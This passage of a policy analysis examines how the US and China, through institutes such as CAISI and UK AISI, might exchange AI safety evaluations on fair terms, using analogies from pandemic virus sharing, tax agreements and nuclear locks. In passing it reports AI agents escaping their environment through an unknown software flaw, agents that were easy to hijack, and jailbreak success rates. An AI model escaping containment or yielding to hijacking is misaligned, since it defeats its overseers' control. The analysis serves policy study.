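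By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models that were only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro did better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, which tests whether models can translate software tools from one programming language to another. CAISI sensibly committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It also reported a result that favored DeepSeek, finding that V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

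CAISI built PortBench itself and has kept the tasks private. This stops developers from training on them, but it also stops a Chinese institute from repeating the test on a Chinese model. DeepSeek's score on the cyber benchmark is also less certain because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

The joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came about a week after the model's launch. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes its two parts. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. The institutes also used "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview.

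| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ExploitBench score** | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| **Flaws that gave full control** | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| **Average steps completed in "The Last Ones"** | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would be less useful to an attacker than these scores suggest. Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the American models. Outsiders can therefore check the results for Kimi K3 more easily than those for the American models.

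If CAISI can learn how dangerous DeepSeek's models are by downloading and testing them without asking, it need not trade its own results for that information and has less reason to offer anything. But CAISI cannot learn from the downloaded parameters which incidents the developer has had, which safety tests it ran or what its unreleased models can do. Chinese institutions might still offer CAISI that information.

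Moonshot may have got some use from the joint test. In October 2026 it launched an upgraded Kimi model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks was deliberately limited, according to *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. There is no evidence that the British and American findings prompted the change.

### Chinese access to American models

Chinese institutions cannot do the same with the leading American models, whose developers keep the parameters private. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the project grew to about 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive,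 Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

The US government then added its own restriction. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against dangerous cyber and biological requests. Three days later, Lutnick ordered the company to suspend exports of Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 and to bar foreign nationals from using them. The administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might use the models for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models entirely. By mid-July, the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

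The order shows how uneven American authority is. The Commerce Department could force a company to cut off foreign users within days, but no agency could require it to submit a model for safety testing. Because the order applied to foreign nationals, it also covered people from countries other than China, such as British and Japanese citizens. Asia Society suggests that the order may have pushed other countries towards Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off.

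There is a good reason to refuse access, because a model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to attackers, and a tester with unrestricted use of it could use it for purposes other than testing. Chinese researchers reply that nobody can properly assess a system's safety without access to it. Asia Society notes that Washington can easily interpret this as a demand for American technology, while Beijing sees American laboratories working ever more closely with their government's security agencies. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave access off the agenda of the US-China talks because it is politically impossible.

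As a result, the two sides of an exchange cannot check each other's claims equally well. A Chinese institute can run DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks and dispute CAISI's scores, but it would have to trust the figures in any British report it received on Mythos 5.

### Exposure to harm

Countries also differ in how much they stand to lose from an AI failure, which affects how badly they want information. A country that urgently needs a warning is in a poor position to bargain with one that feels safe, since it can hardly threaten to go without the warning and the other country is under less pressure to answer quickly.

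Unequal exposure results partly from the other inequalities. Members of Project Glasswing could start repairing their systems before attackers had comparable tools, while organisations outside it had to find the same flaws themselves or wait for someone else to fix them. Countries that rely on cheap open-weight models face a different risk. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, and CAISI found that agents built on them were easy to hijack. A ministry in a country without a testing institute could install such an agent and learn about the weakness only after an attack.

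A rich country can be more exposed than a poor one because it has more hospitals, banks and power stations that depend on computers, though it also has more people who can repair them. According to the two institutes, Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access and told it to do so. America, China and India all have such networks, so all three have some reason to want Moonshot's safeguards to improve.

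### Whether the inequality is temporary

One objection is that the gaps are closing. Chen (2026), in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*, reported that Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in general tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, and that GLM-5.2 had already undermined the Western consensus that Chinese models were at least six months behind. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Kimi K3's cyber results are a reason for caution, since a model can be close to the frontier in general ability but well behind it in a particular dangerous capability.

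Sheehan argues that China is ahead in some respects. Over four years its regulators have built a system of mandatory registration and testing, with technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. They have also made rules for labelling AI-generated content and for companion chatbots, and are developing safeguards for AI agents. In Sheehan's view they did this without slowing innovation dramatically, and Americans could learn from the regulatory system without copying the censorship. A Chinese regulator could tell CAISI how testing works when companies cannot decline it, which CAISI has had no chance to learn for itself.

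The early rules dealt mainly with what AI systems told the public, so years of enforcing them may have taught officials little about models that attack networks or escape human control. Other Chinese work is more directly relevant. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing risks from frontier models. Two months later the national cybersecurity standards committee issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which grades risks and covers cyber and biological misuse as well as loss of control. Sheehan expects that future breakthroughs in safety testing may just as well come from China, whose researchers have been inventive despite having far less computing power.

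The objection is therefore strongest for knowledge, where a few good papers could change who has more to teach. China is already ahead in legal power over companies. Better Chinese models alone are unlikely to even out access, which depends on whether developers publish their models' parameters. If DeepSeek and Moonshot caught up with the American laboratories and kept publishing, CAISI could test the best Chinese models while Chinese institutes still could not test the best American ones. If they stopped publishing, CAISI would have to ask for access too.

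## What counts as an equivalent return

Evaluation reports have no common unit, so if CAISI and a much smaller institute agreed to give each other an equivalent return, they would first have to choose a standard of comparison.

### Six standards

Negotiators can choose from at least six standards, all of which have uses outside AI.

| Standard | What each side owes | A use outside AI |
|---|---|---|
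| **Item for item** | One item for every item it receives | One-for-one prisoner exchanges |
| **Same duty** | Whatever a single rule, worded identically for both, requires | European states' duty to announce military exercises above a set size |
| **Same share** | The same fraction of what it holds | A tithe, which takes a tenth of every harvest |
| **Equal effort** | The same fraction of its means | NATO's targets for defence spending as a share of national income |
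| **Equal value** | Enough for the other side to gain as much as it does | Patent swaps in which one company pays the other the difference |
| **Another good** | Access, training, tools or money in return for information | Vaccines in return for virus samples |

The item-for-item and same-share standards both count what the giver sends. The equal-effort standard measures what the giver sacrifices, and the equal-value standard measures what the recipient gains. The same-duty standard requires both sides to follow the same rule, however much or little it obliges each to send. This makes it the easiest standard to write into a treaty, and also the easiest to satisfy on paper while one side sends almost nothing.

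### A large and a small institute

In a hypothetical example, institute A runs 50 evaluations a year on a budget of 100, and institute B runs 5 on a budget of 10. Of A's evaluations, 20 cover models that companies let it test before release, 20 cover released models whose parameters are private, and 10 cover open-weight models. B has no special access, so all 5 of its evaluations cover open-weight models.

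Each standard needs one more term, such as how large the share should be, before it gives a number. The terms below are only examples.

| Standard | Term | A sends per year | B sends per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Item for item** | As many as B can match | 5 (10% of its evaluations) | 5 (100%) |
| **Same duty, version 1** | Every evaluation of an unreleased model | 20 (40%) | 0 |
| **Same duty, version 2** | Every evaluation of an open-weight model | 10 (20%) | 5 (100%) |
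| **Same share** | One fifth of all evaluations | 10 (20%) | 1 (20%) |
| **Equal effort** | 4% of budget spent on sharing | 18 (36%) | 1 every two years (10%) |

The equal-effort figures depend on what sharing costs. Four per cent of budget is 4 for A and 0.4 for B. Suppose each institute pays 0.3 a year for a secure connection and legal advice, plus 0.2 for each report it prepares for a foreign reader. After the fixed costs, A has 3.7 left, enough for 18 reports, while B has 0.1, enough for half a report. Without the fixed costs, A could send 20 reports and B 2, in proportion to their budgets.

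B would probably consider item-for-item exchange unfair, since it hands over everything it learned in a year and receives a tenth of what A learned. A also chooses which tenth, and can send its five least informative reports. Either side can cheat by splitting one evaluation into several reports, or by sending reports it was about to publish anyway. The standard is also wasteful, because 45 of A's evaluations never reach B even though A could share them with little extra effort.

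When both institutes have the same duty, the burden on each depends on how the rule is worded. A would object to a rule about unreleased models, because it would have to send 20 reports and receive none. B would object to a rule about open-weight models, because it would again have to share all its work. Both rules treat the institutes identically on paper, so each side can gain an advantage in negotiations by proposing a rule that mostly applies to the other. Later, A could avoid the rule about unreleased models by delaying an evaluation until the company had released the model.

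The same duty works better for incidents, because a country that has had no serious incident owes no report, even if its partners have shared reports of their own.

A might complain that when both institutes share the same fraction, it gives ten reports and receives one. But B has more reason to worry about cheating, because only A knows how many evaluations it has run. If A relabels 25 of them as internal trials, the fifth it owes falls from ten reports to five. A can also choose uninformative reports to share. The institutes could prevent that by drawing reports at random from a complete list of titles, though B would still have to trust that the list was complete.

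An equal-effort standard would bother both institutes, because A would send 18 reports a year for half a report in return, and three quarters of B's contribution would go on lawyers and a secure connection. It is also the easiest of these standards to game, because an institute can meet it by being inefficient. If A spent 0.4 on preparing each report instead of 0.2, it would owe 9 a year instead of 18. It could also count the salaries of people who would have written the reports anyway.

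Requiring returns of equal value can be the hardest standard on B. Suppose one of A's reports saves B 30 working days, and one of B's saves A 3 days. B's whole annual output is worth 15 days to A, half of what B gains from one of A's reports. B knows less, so it gains more from each report and owes more in return. The result would reverse if B had found something that A badly needed and could not have found itself. Each side also has a reason to understate how useful the other's reports were, and the other side can hardly check.

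B could instead offer test questions in its national language or lend a skilled employee for a year, which suits an institute with almost no test results to return. But an employee's time and a test report have no common measure of value, so the two sides have to bargain over what counts as equal. The giver can also cheat by making vague promises. If A promised B "capacity building" in return for incident reports, it could send an outdated tool and a slide deck and claim to have kept its promise.

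### Virus samples in return for vaccines

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need fresh samples. Since 1952 the World Health Organization (WHO) has run a network in which national laboratories send samples to a few specialised centres, mostly in rich countries. The centres identify dangerous strains and pass suitable viruses to manufacturers. For half a century, the countries that supplied samples received risk assessments and laboratory help in return but had no claim on the vaccines.

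By the end of 2006, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Around that time, Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to the WHO. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had developed a trial vaccine from an Indonesian strain without Indonesia's permission. In a pandemic, Indonesia would have had to buy such a vaccine at a price it could hardly afford, and rich countries had already reserved much of the supply. She also objected that sharing the strain broke WHO guidance from 2005, which had promised that WHO centres would not pass viruses outside their network without the supplier's consent.

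The refusal put Indonesians and everyone else at risk. Without samples, foreign laboratories could not tell whether the virus was adapting to spread between people or whether the vaccines in development still matched it. But it worked as a bargaining move because nobody could get current Indonesian strains anywhere else. In May 2007 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, called for new terms. Indonesia sent a few samples, and four years of negotiation followed.

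The Assembly adopted the result, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, in May 2011. It places the sharing of viruses and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing", and it has three main parts:

- **Transfer agreements.** One standard agreement covers transfers between laboratories inside the network, which should not seek patents on the samples. The other is a binding contract between WHO and any outside recipient, such as a vaccine manufacturer.
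- **Vaccine commitments.** In that contract, a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs accepts at least two of six obligations. It can donate a tenth of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as the doses leave the factory, for example, or reserve a tenth at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. The tenth is negotiable between 5% and 20%.
- **A yearly contribution.** Companies that use the network jointly pay half its running costs, which the Framework put at about $28 million a year.

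WHO distributes the vaccine doses by risk and need, so a country's claim on them does not grow with the number of virus samples it sends. Indonesia won a return for poorer countries in general, including those that had never supplied anything. This avoided having to decide how many doses a sample is worth, a problem that would probably have made any attempt to compensate countries for each sample fail.

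It is harder to say whether the return is equivalent in practice. The companies pay every year, but their promise to supply doses is untested because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011. A government might also stop a manufacturer from delivering them. India restricted exports of Covid vaccines in 2021 when its own epidemic worsened, and a contract between WHO and a company could hardly override such an order. Indonesia had to supply its samples before an outbreak spread, while the main return would come during a pandemic, when the givers would be least willing to part with it.

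The Framework also has a gap that matters for AI. It covers physical virus samples, but a laboratory can now build a vaccine virus from a published genetic sequence. A company that downloads the sequence may never need a sample, and so may never have to sign WHO's contract.

### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a wider Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Article 12 would extend the bargain to other pathogens with pandemic potential and to their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would offer WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production of the relevant vaccines, drugs and tests, with at least 10% donated and the rest sold at affordable prices. The members left the working rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which they have not finished. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*,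 a reprint of a WHO statement, says countries cannot sign or ratify the Agreement until they finalise the annex.

The members had hoped to present the annex in May 2026 but asked for up to another year. Their July meeting also ended without consensus. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries wanted to let users retrieve genetic sequences anonymously. Countries would then have to share their pathogens quickly, while companies using the data would not have to sign enforceable contracts with WHO. The newspaper pointed out that developing countries would have no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines and treatments.

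Anonymous access lets scientists start work within minutes, and a database that requires a signature may lose them to one that doesn't. But WHO cannot ask a company for doses if it does not know that the company used the data. Sharing data and supplying doses are therefore on an equal footing only if somebody records who takes which data.

In September the negotiators discussed which laboratories and sequence databases should take part and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Ramakrishnan reported for the advocacy group Third World Network, in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), that they reached no consensus, though delegates saw their positions converging. A note in the draft left open whether to exclude influenza viruses, presumably because the 2011 Framework already covers them. After another meeting in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate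 commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

An AI institute that posts its test questions publicly has the same problem as a country that publishes a genetic sequence. A foreign laboratory can use the questions without the institute finding out or receiving anything in return. If the institute wants a return, it has to set its terms before it releases the questions.

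The influenza case is a poor guide to AI in other ways. Indonesia had virus samples that nobody else could supply, but a small AI institute rarely has anything comparable, because anyone can download the open-weight models it tests. It may, however, be the only source of information on an incident in its own country. Vaccine doses are easy to count, so a tenth of production is a clear amount, but nobody knows what a tenth of the protection from an evaluation result would be. The countries that received virus samples also had different things to give back, whereas a laboratory such as OpenAI controls both the model and most of the knowledge about its dangers.

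### American tax agreements

The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so it needs information about their foreign bank accounts. Under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA), foreign banks that do not report their American customers can face a 30% withholding tax on their income from American sources. Privacy laws in many countries did not let banks report directly to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The US Treasury therefore offered agreements under which banks report to their own government, which passes the data to the IRS. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)* (2022) counted 113 countries with such agreements.

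The US Treasury drafted two versions of its model agreement. FM magazine's *US releases model intergovernmental agreement to fight tax evasion* explains that the nonreciprocal version does not require the United States to send account information back. Under the reciprocal version, the United States sends the information it already collects about accounts held by the partner country's residents and promises to work towards equivalent exchange.

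In Article 6 of the *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014), the standard text of the reciprocal version, the United States acknowledges "the need to achieve equivalent levels of reciprocal automatic information exchange". It commits to reaching them by "pursuing the adoption of regulations and advocating and supporting relevant legislation". Article 2 lists what each side must send every year.

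| Information about each account | Partner country sends | United States sends |
|---|---|---|
| **Holder's name, address and tax number** | Yes | Yes |
| **Individuals who control the company or trust that holds it** | Yes, if they are American | No |
| **Balance at the end of the year** | Yes | No |
| **Interest on deposits** | Yes | Only for individuals whose deposits earn over $10 a year |
| **Dividends and other income from investments** | From any country | Only from American sources |
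| **Proceeds from selling investments** | Yes | No |

For example, if an American hides money in a shell company's account in Germany, Germany must tell the IRS who controls the company and how much the account contains. But the United States doesn't have to report a German who hides money in a shell company's deposit account there, because it reports deposits only when an individual holds them.

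Enforcement is just as uneven. Either government can complain about a bank in the other country. If a foreign bank's serious violation continues for 18 months after the complaint, the United States must treat the bank as nonparticipating, which exposes it to the 30% tax. The agreement contains no such penalty for an American bank. A partner is entitled to any better terms another country obtains, but only on how the United States treats the partner's banks, so this clause does not increase the information the United States sends.

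Two official reviews confirmed the imbalance. *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared FATCA with the Common Reporting Standard, which other countries had modelled on FATCA to exchange account data on the same terms. Treasury officials told GAO that Congress would have to change the law in five ways to match the standard. American banks would need to identify accounts held by residents of partner countries, and to report the accounts' balances, non-American income, sales proceeds and the foreign owners of certain passive companies.

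GAO also found little reason for the United States to make these changes. Adopting the common standard would give the IRS no more information about Americans' accounts and could create new costs for American banks. Three years later, the Congressional Research Service reported that the IRS still received more information than its partners did and that full reciprocity still required legislation.

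The administration did ask for that legislation. Its budget for the 2023 fiscal year proposed full reciprocity, and the Treasury Department's *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals* (2024) again proposed making financial institutions report more information for exchange. The gap has apparently remained. A tax practitioner's blog post, *What Is a FATCA Intergovernmental Agreement and Is It Really Two-Way?* (2026), still described a "one-way reporting gap", although a blog is weaker evidence than an official review.

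The United States has arguably still kept its promise. It promised to pursue regulations and support legislation, and it did support legislation in successive budgets. Because it promised only effort, a partner that receives no balances may have no grounds to claim a breach.

In 2018 the European Parliament still regretted the "inherent lack of reciprocity" and asked member states to suspend their agreements together until the United States accepted a multilateral system. The law review article *Should the United States Adopt CRS?* relayed reports that the European Union might blacklist the United States as a tax jurisdiction if it did not agree to the common standard by June 2019. Agence Europe's *MEPs want EU to negotiate a common agreement with US* reported that members of the Parliament were still asking for full reciprocity some years later. The Congressional Research Service noted that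 partners could also tax payments to American banks. A country that did so alone would risk a dispute with the United States, whose financial market is much larger, which may be why the Parliament wanted member states to act together.

Many governments accepted these terms because their banks would escape the 30% tax. This was a real return if information can be repaid with a different good, but the United States had created the threat it was offering to lift. A country that receives only relief from a threat is no better off than before the threat existed, so it is hard to call the exchange fair, even if both sides sign willingly.

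The agreements also show why volume is a poor measure of value. GAO found that the IRS struggled to match foreign banks' reports with tax returns because many taxpayer numbers were missing or wrong, and that the IRS had stopped pursuing its overall plan for using the data. The partners had sent more data than they received, but the United States did not get the full benefit of what they sent.

The same duty has worked better among the more than 100 countries that have adopted the Common Reporting Standard, including some with very few banks. A small country sends fewer records, and because every bank fills in the same fields, neither side has to argue about what a record is worth.

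AI evaluation reports have no such standard fields. Anyone can compare the two lists in the tax agreement and see which balances are missing, but two evaluation reports may differ in the tasks, the number of attempts and the safeguards switched off, so a shortfall is much harder to show. AI institutes also have no penalty like the 30% tax. The tax data mostly describe private customers, whereas a report on a model's ability to attack networks can reveal what the country itself can do.

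The main similarity is that the officials making the promise could not deliver it alone. The Treasury needed Congress, and CAISI needs the consent of American companies. If CAISI promised a foreign institute "equivalent levels" of test results in the same terms, it could keep its word just by asking the companies for permission, even if they refused. A partner would do better to ask for specific results that CAISI already has the right to share, with a date for each.

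## What disclosure costs the giver, and how limits on use reduce the cost

CAISI may have good reason to withhold a result even when it has the right to share it. Safety information describes what dangerous AI systems can do and how to stop them, and a rival can use both. The giver can weigh this risk against whatever it receives in return and the spillover benefit, which is what it gains when foreign AI systems become safer.

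### How safety information can help a rival

A test for a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability. To find out whether a model can attack a network, testers write a set of tasks and a program that scores each attempt. A developer can then train a model to attack networks better by rewarding it for higher scores on the same tasks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, gives tests of cyber ability as an example of safety technology that others can repurpose this way.

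A test result gives away less, but a rival can still learn from it how capable a model is. When UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished a 32-step network attack, Chinese institutes, which had no access to the model, learned that current methods were enough to automate such an attack and roughly how much computation that took. A military laboratory could then fund work on the same goal with less fear of wasting money.

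An incident report exposes a weakness. OpenAI's agents escaped through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, and until the maker and its customers had patched it, an attacker could have learned from an accurate account how to repeat the escape. Most of that risk disappears after the patch. Embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits last longer, and because they fall on the company, a public institute that passes on the company's report may underestimate the harm.

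Some safety methods help a rival without any repurposing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. RAND points out that the raters can reward loyalty to Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom. Research into the internal workings of models, which aims to show whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Such designs are especially useful to Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips because of American export controls.

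One reply is that China's researchers will soon discover most of these things themselves. RAND accepts this in part but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter if progress speeds up. If cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February 2026, a six-month lead means having about 2.4 times the capability.

### Which research rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) groups the risks of joint work into four kinds. The work might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere. It might help the rival more than the giver and so narrow the giver's lead. It might expose secrets outside AI; for example, a team that models cyberattacks on a power grid needs to know where the grid is weak. Or it might give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a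 backdoor in shared software.

They then rated four areas of research against these risks.

| | Advances AI abilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
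| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its training used. It scores well because the parties can agree beforehand which facts to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, members could photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still notice what security systems it has, and a partner who helped design the checking tools could build in a way to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

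Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft. They mostly codify what everyone already knows. Countries sometimes use standards to favour their own companies, though the authors regard Chinese misuse of the process as the exception.

Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software. It scores worse because a partner can use computing power meant for safety research to develop something dangerous. General testing software, such as UK AISI's Inspect, carries much less risk.

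Evaluations are riskiest to share when they cover weapons or cyberattacks, because the testers need specialist and sometimes secret knowledge. These evaluations also depend on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their scores on many tasks, and developers have since built this technique into some of their products. A partner who learned a new technique in a joint test could also build it into its own products. Tests for false or biased content don't require such secrets.

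Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are probably the most suitable areas, without advising against the other two. Their ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured how much a rival gained from any such exchange, and they deliberately left the benefits of cooperation for later work. That omission matters because sharing protocols is low-risk partly because it conveys little information. For example, two countries can agree on what an AI incident is without either reporting one. The risk ratings for evaluations may also now be too low. The paper came out before any model could finish UK AISI's simulated network attack, and the newest cyber tests involve turning real browser flaws into working attacks.

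Scientists collaborated across borders without waiting for governments to settle these questions. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. Withholding a method gives no protection once a journal has published it.

### Topics on which both countries already agree

A low-risk topic is useful only if both sides want to discuss it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in what each country tells its own people. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, company white papers and papers that announced new models. They left out international declarations because governments write them partly for foreigners.

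Researchers who could read both languages went through the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or the form of governance they discussed. Two authors then graded how far the countries agreed on each subject, first separately and then by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the passages agreed, "moderate" that there were also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different views or priorities. The main grades were:

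| Agreement | Risks | Forms of governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing experts, companies and officials together |
| **Moderate** | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
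| **Weak** | Privacy | Information disclosure; risk assessments; liability; controls on data and computing power; pilot schemes |

The weak grade for information disclosure is poor evidence of whether two testing institutes could share reports in private, because the category is broad and includes what companies tell the public. The grade is still discouraging for anyone who wants the two countries to exchange test results.

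The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities does not reflect a difference that could make an exchange much less useful. Both countries worry that AI could help someone make chemical weapons. But a Chinese state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals as part of content security, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. The American documents focused on how much a model adds to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. An American institute that received a Chinese score on hazardous chemicals might therefore learn whether the model produces forbidden text, but almost nothing about how much it would help someone make a weapon.

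Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security and ways to stop criminals and terrorists from obtaining advanced models. They would limit talks on technical standards to commercial product safety, such as reliability. Industry groups could bring in Chinese companies to work on labelling AI-generated content, and experts outside government could compare registration systems.

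Their first recommendation seems to conflict with Bucknall and colleagues, who find that weapons and cyber tests expose the most secrets. The two are compatible if the governments discuss which dangers to test for and what results should cause alarm, but don't share the test questions.

The findings are somewhat dated. Executive agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese sample predates the 2025 safety framework that covers cyber and biological misuse. The paper also used no formal measure of how often its coders agreed, and it warns that the topics countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

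### The 25-to-2 rule

Sheehan offers a rule of thumb for sharing technical methods, using illustrative numbers. If a method would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. To apply this rule, an official would need to know how much a method adds to both safety and capability. If exchanging techniques seems too risky, Sheehan adds, officials can fall back on discussing general approaches to testing.

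The two percentages apply to different quantities. Suppose the United States loses 10 units a year in expected damage from accidents with Chinese AI, and 100 units a year in sales and military advantage from competition with Chinese AI. Suppose also that accident losses change in proportion to the accident rate, and competitive losses in proportion to Chinese capability. Sharing a method that cuts accidents by 25% and raises capability by 2% then saves the United States 2.5 units and loses it 2, so sharing is worthwhile. If accident losses are only 5 units a year, sharing saves 1.25 and still loses 2. The break-even point comes when competitive losses are 12.5 times accident losses. Two officials could therefore agree about what a method does and still disagree about sharing it, because one of them fears accidents more.

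Calling a model "safer" also requires specifying how safety is measured. A one-quarter cut in the jailbreak success rates that CAISI measured would lower DeepSeek's from 94% to 70.5% and the American models' from 8% to 6%. But an attacker who can make five independent attempts would still succeed against DeepSeek's model 99.8% of the time, so the cut would provide almost no protection. Against an American model, the same attacker's chance of success would fall from 34% to 27%, which is a useful reduction.

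"More capable" is even harder to define. The zero on CAISI's ability scale is arbitrary, so 2% of a model's score has no fixed meaning. Small improvements can also have large effects on long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model completes each with a probability of 95%, and any failure ends the attempt. The model finishes the attack 19% of the time. If the probability per step rises to 97%, it finishes 38% of the time, so an improvement of about 2% per step doubles the attack's success rate.

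The giver can measure these effects only on models it can run. CAISI could try a new method on DeepSeek's published models before sharing it, but not on an unreleased Chinese model.

Even accurate measurements would not predict how people will use the safer model. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. If a method cuts accidents per task by a quarter, total accidents return to their old level once people use the model a third more often. People may also start using it where mistakes matter more, such as in hospitals or weapons. The rule therefore works best for methods with one narrow use, such as the classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear conversations. It does not apply to test scores or incident reports, which are not methods a developer could adopt.

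### What the United States told the Soviet Union about nuclear locks

Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States started fitting them to weapons in Europe in the early 1960s and shared their basic design with the Soviet Union in the same period. The United States received nothing in exchange, but it still benefited because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

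Bucknall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, give two reasons why sharing was possible. Both governments clearly saw the benefit of avoiding an accidental war, and the early locks were so simple that American experts could explain them without revealing how the weapons worked.

The United States did not share the technology with China or Pakistan, although RAND thinks circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND's main explanation is that American experts had little history of working with their counterparts in either country. American policymakers also feared that better locks would make Pakistan confident enough to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which would increase the overall risk. According to American press reports from 2007, some Pakistanis suspected that American locks would contain a secret switch for disabling their weapons.

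Three cases are too few to show that earlier contact made the difference. The locks had become more complicated by the time China and Pakistan might have received them, so explaining them would probably have revealed more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, had also changed the law. It forbids members to help countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers make nuclear weapons, which complicated any help to Pakistan but not to China, one of the five.

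RAND draws two lessons for AI. American and Chinese experts should meet now, even if they exchange little, because governments may need those relationships later. The two countries would also do better to start with non-technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, because AI safety methods often improve AI's abilities too. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting. All three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of it, while American policymakers had only discussed it.

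The comparison with locks is imperfect because a lock adds nothing to the force of a bomb, whereas training a chatbot on human ratings makes it a better product. The closest equivalents in AI are measures that restrict who can use a system, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's parameters. A laboratory could explain such a rule to a competitor without revealing anything about the model.

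### Four limits on use

A giver can also limit what it loses through disclosure by restricting what the recipient does with the information. Under originator control, the recipient may pass information on only with the supplier's consent. Intelligence agencies rely on this rule, and the WHO guidance that Indonesia invoked in the bird flu dispute included a similar commitment about virus samples. The rule protects the giver against third parties but doesn't restrict the recipient's own use. It also becomes slow in large groups. An institute that bases a warning on reports from six partners needs consent from all six before sending it to anyone else, and a single refusal can block it.

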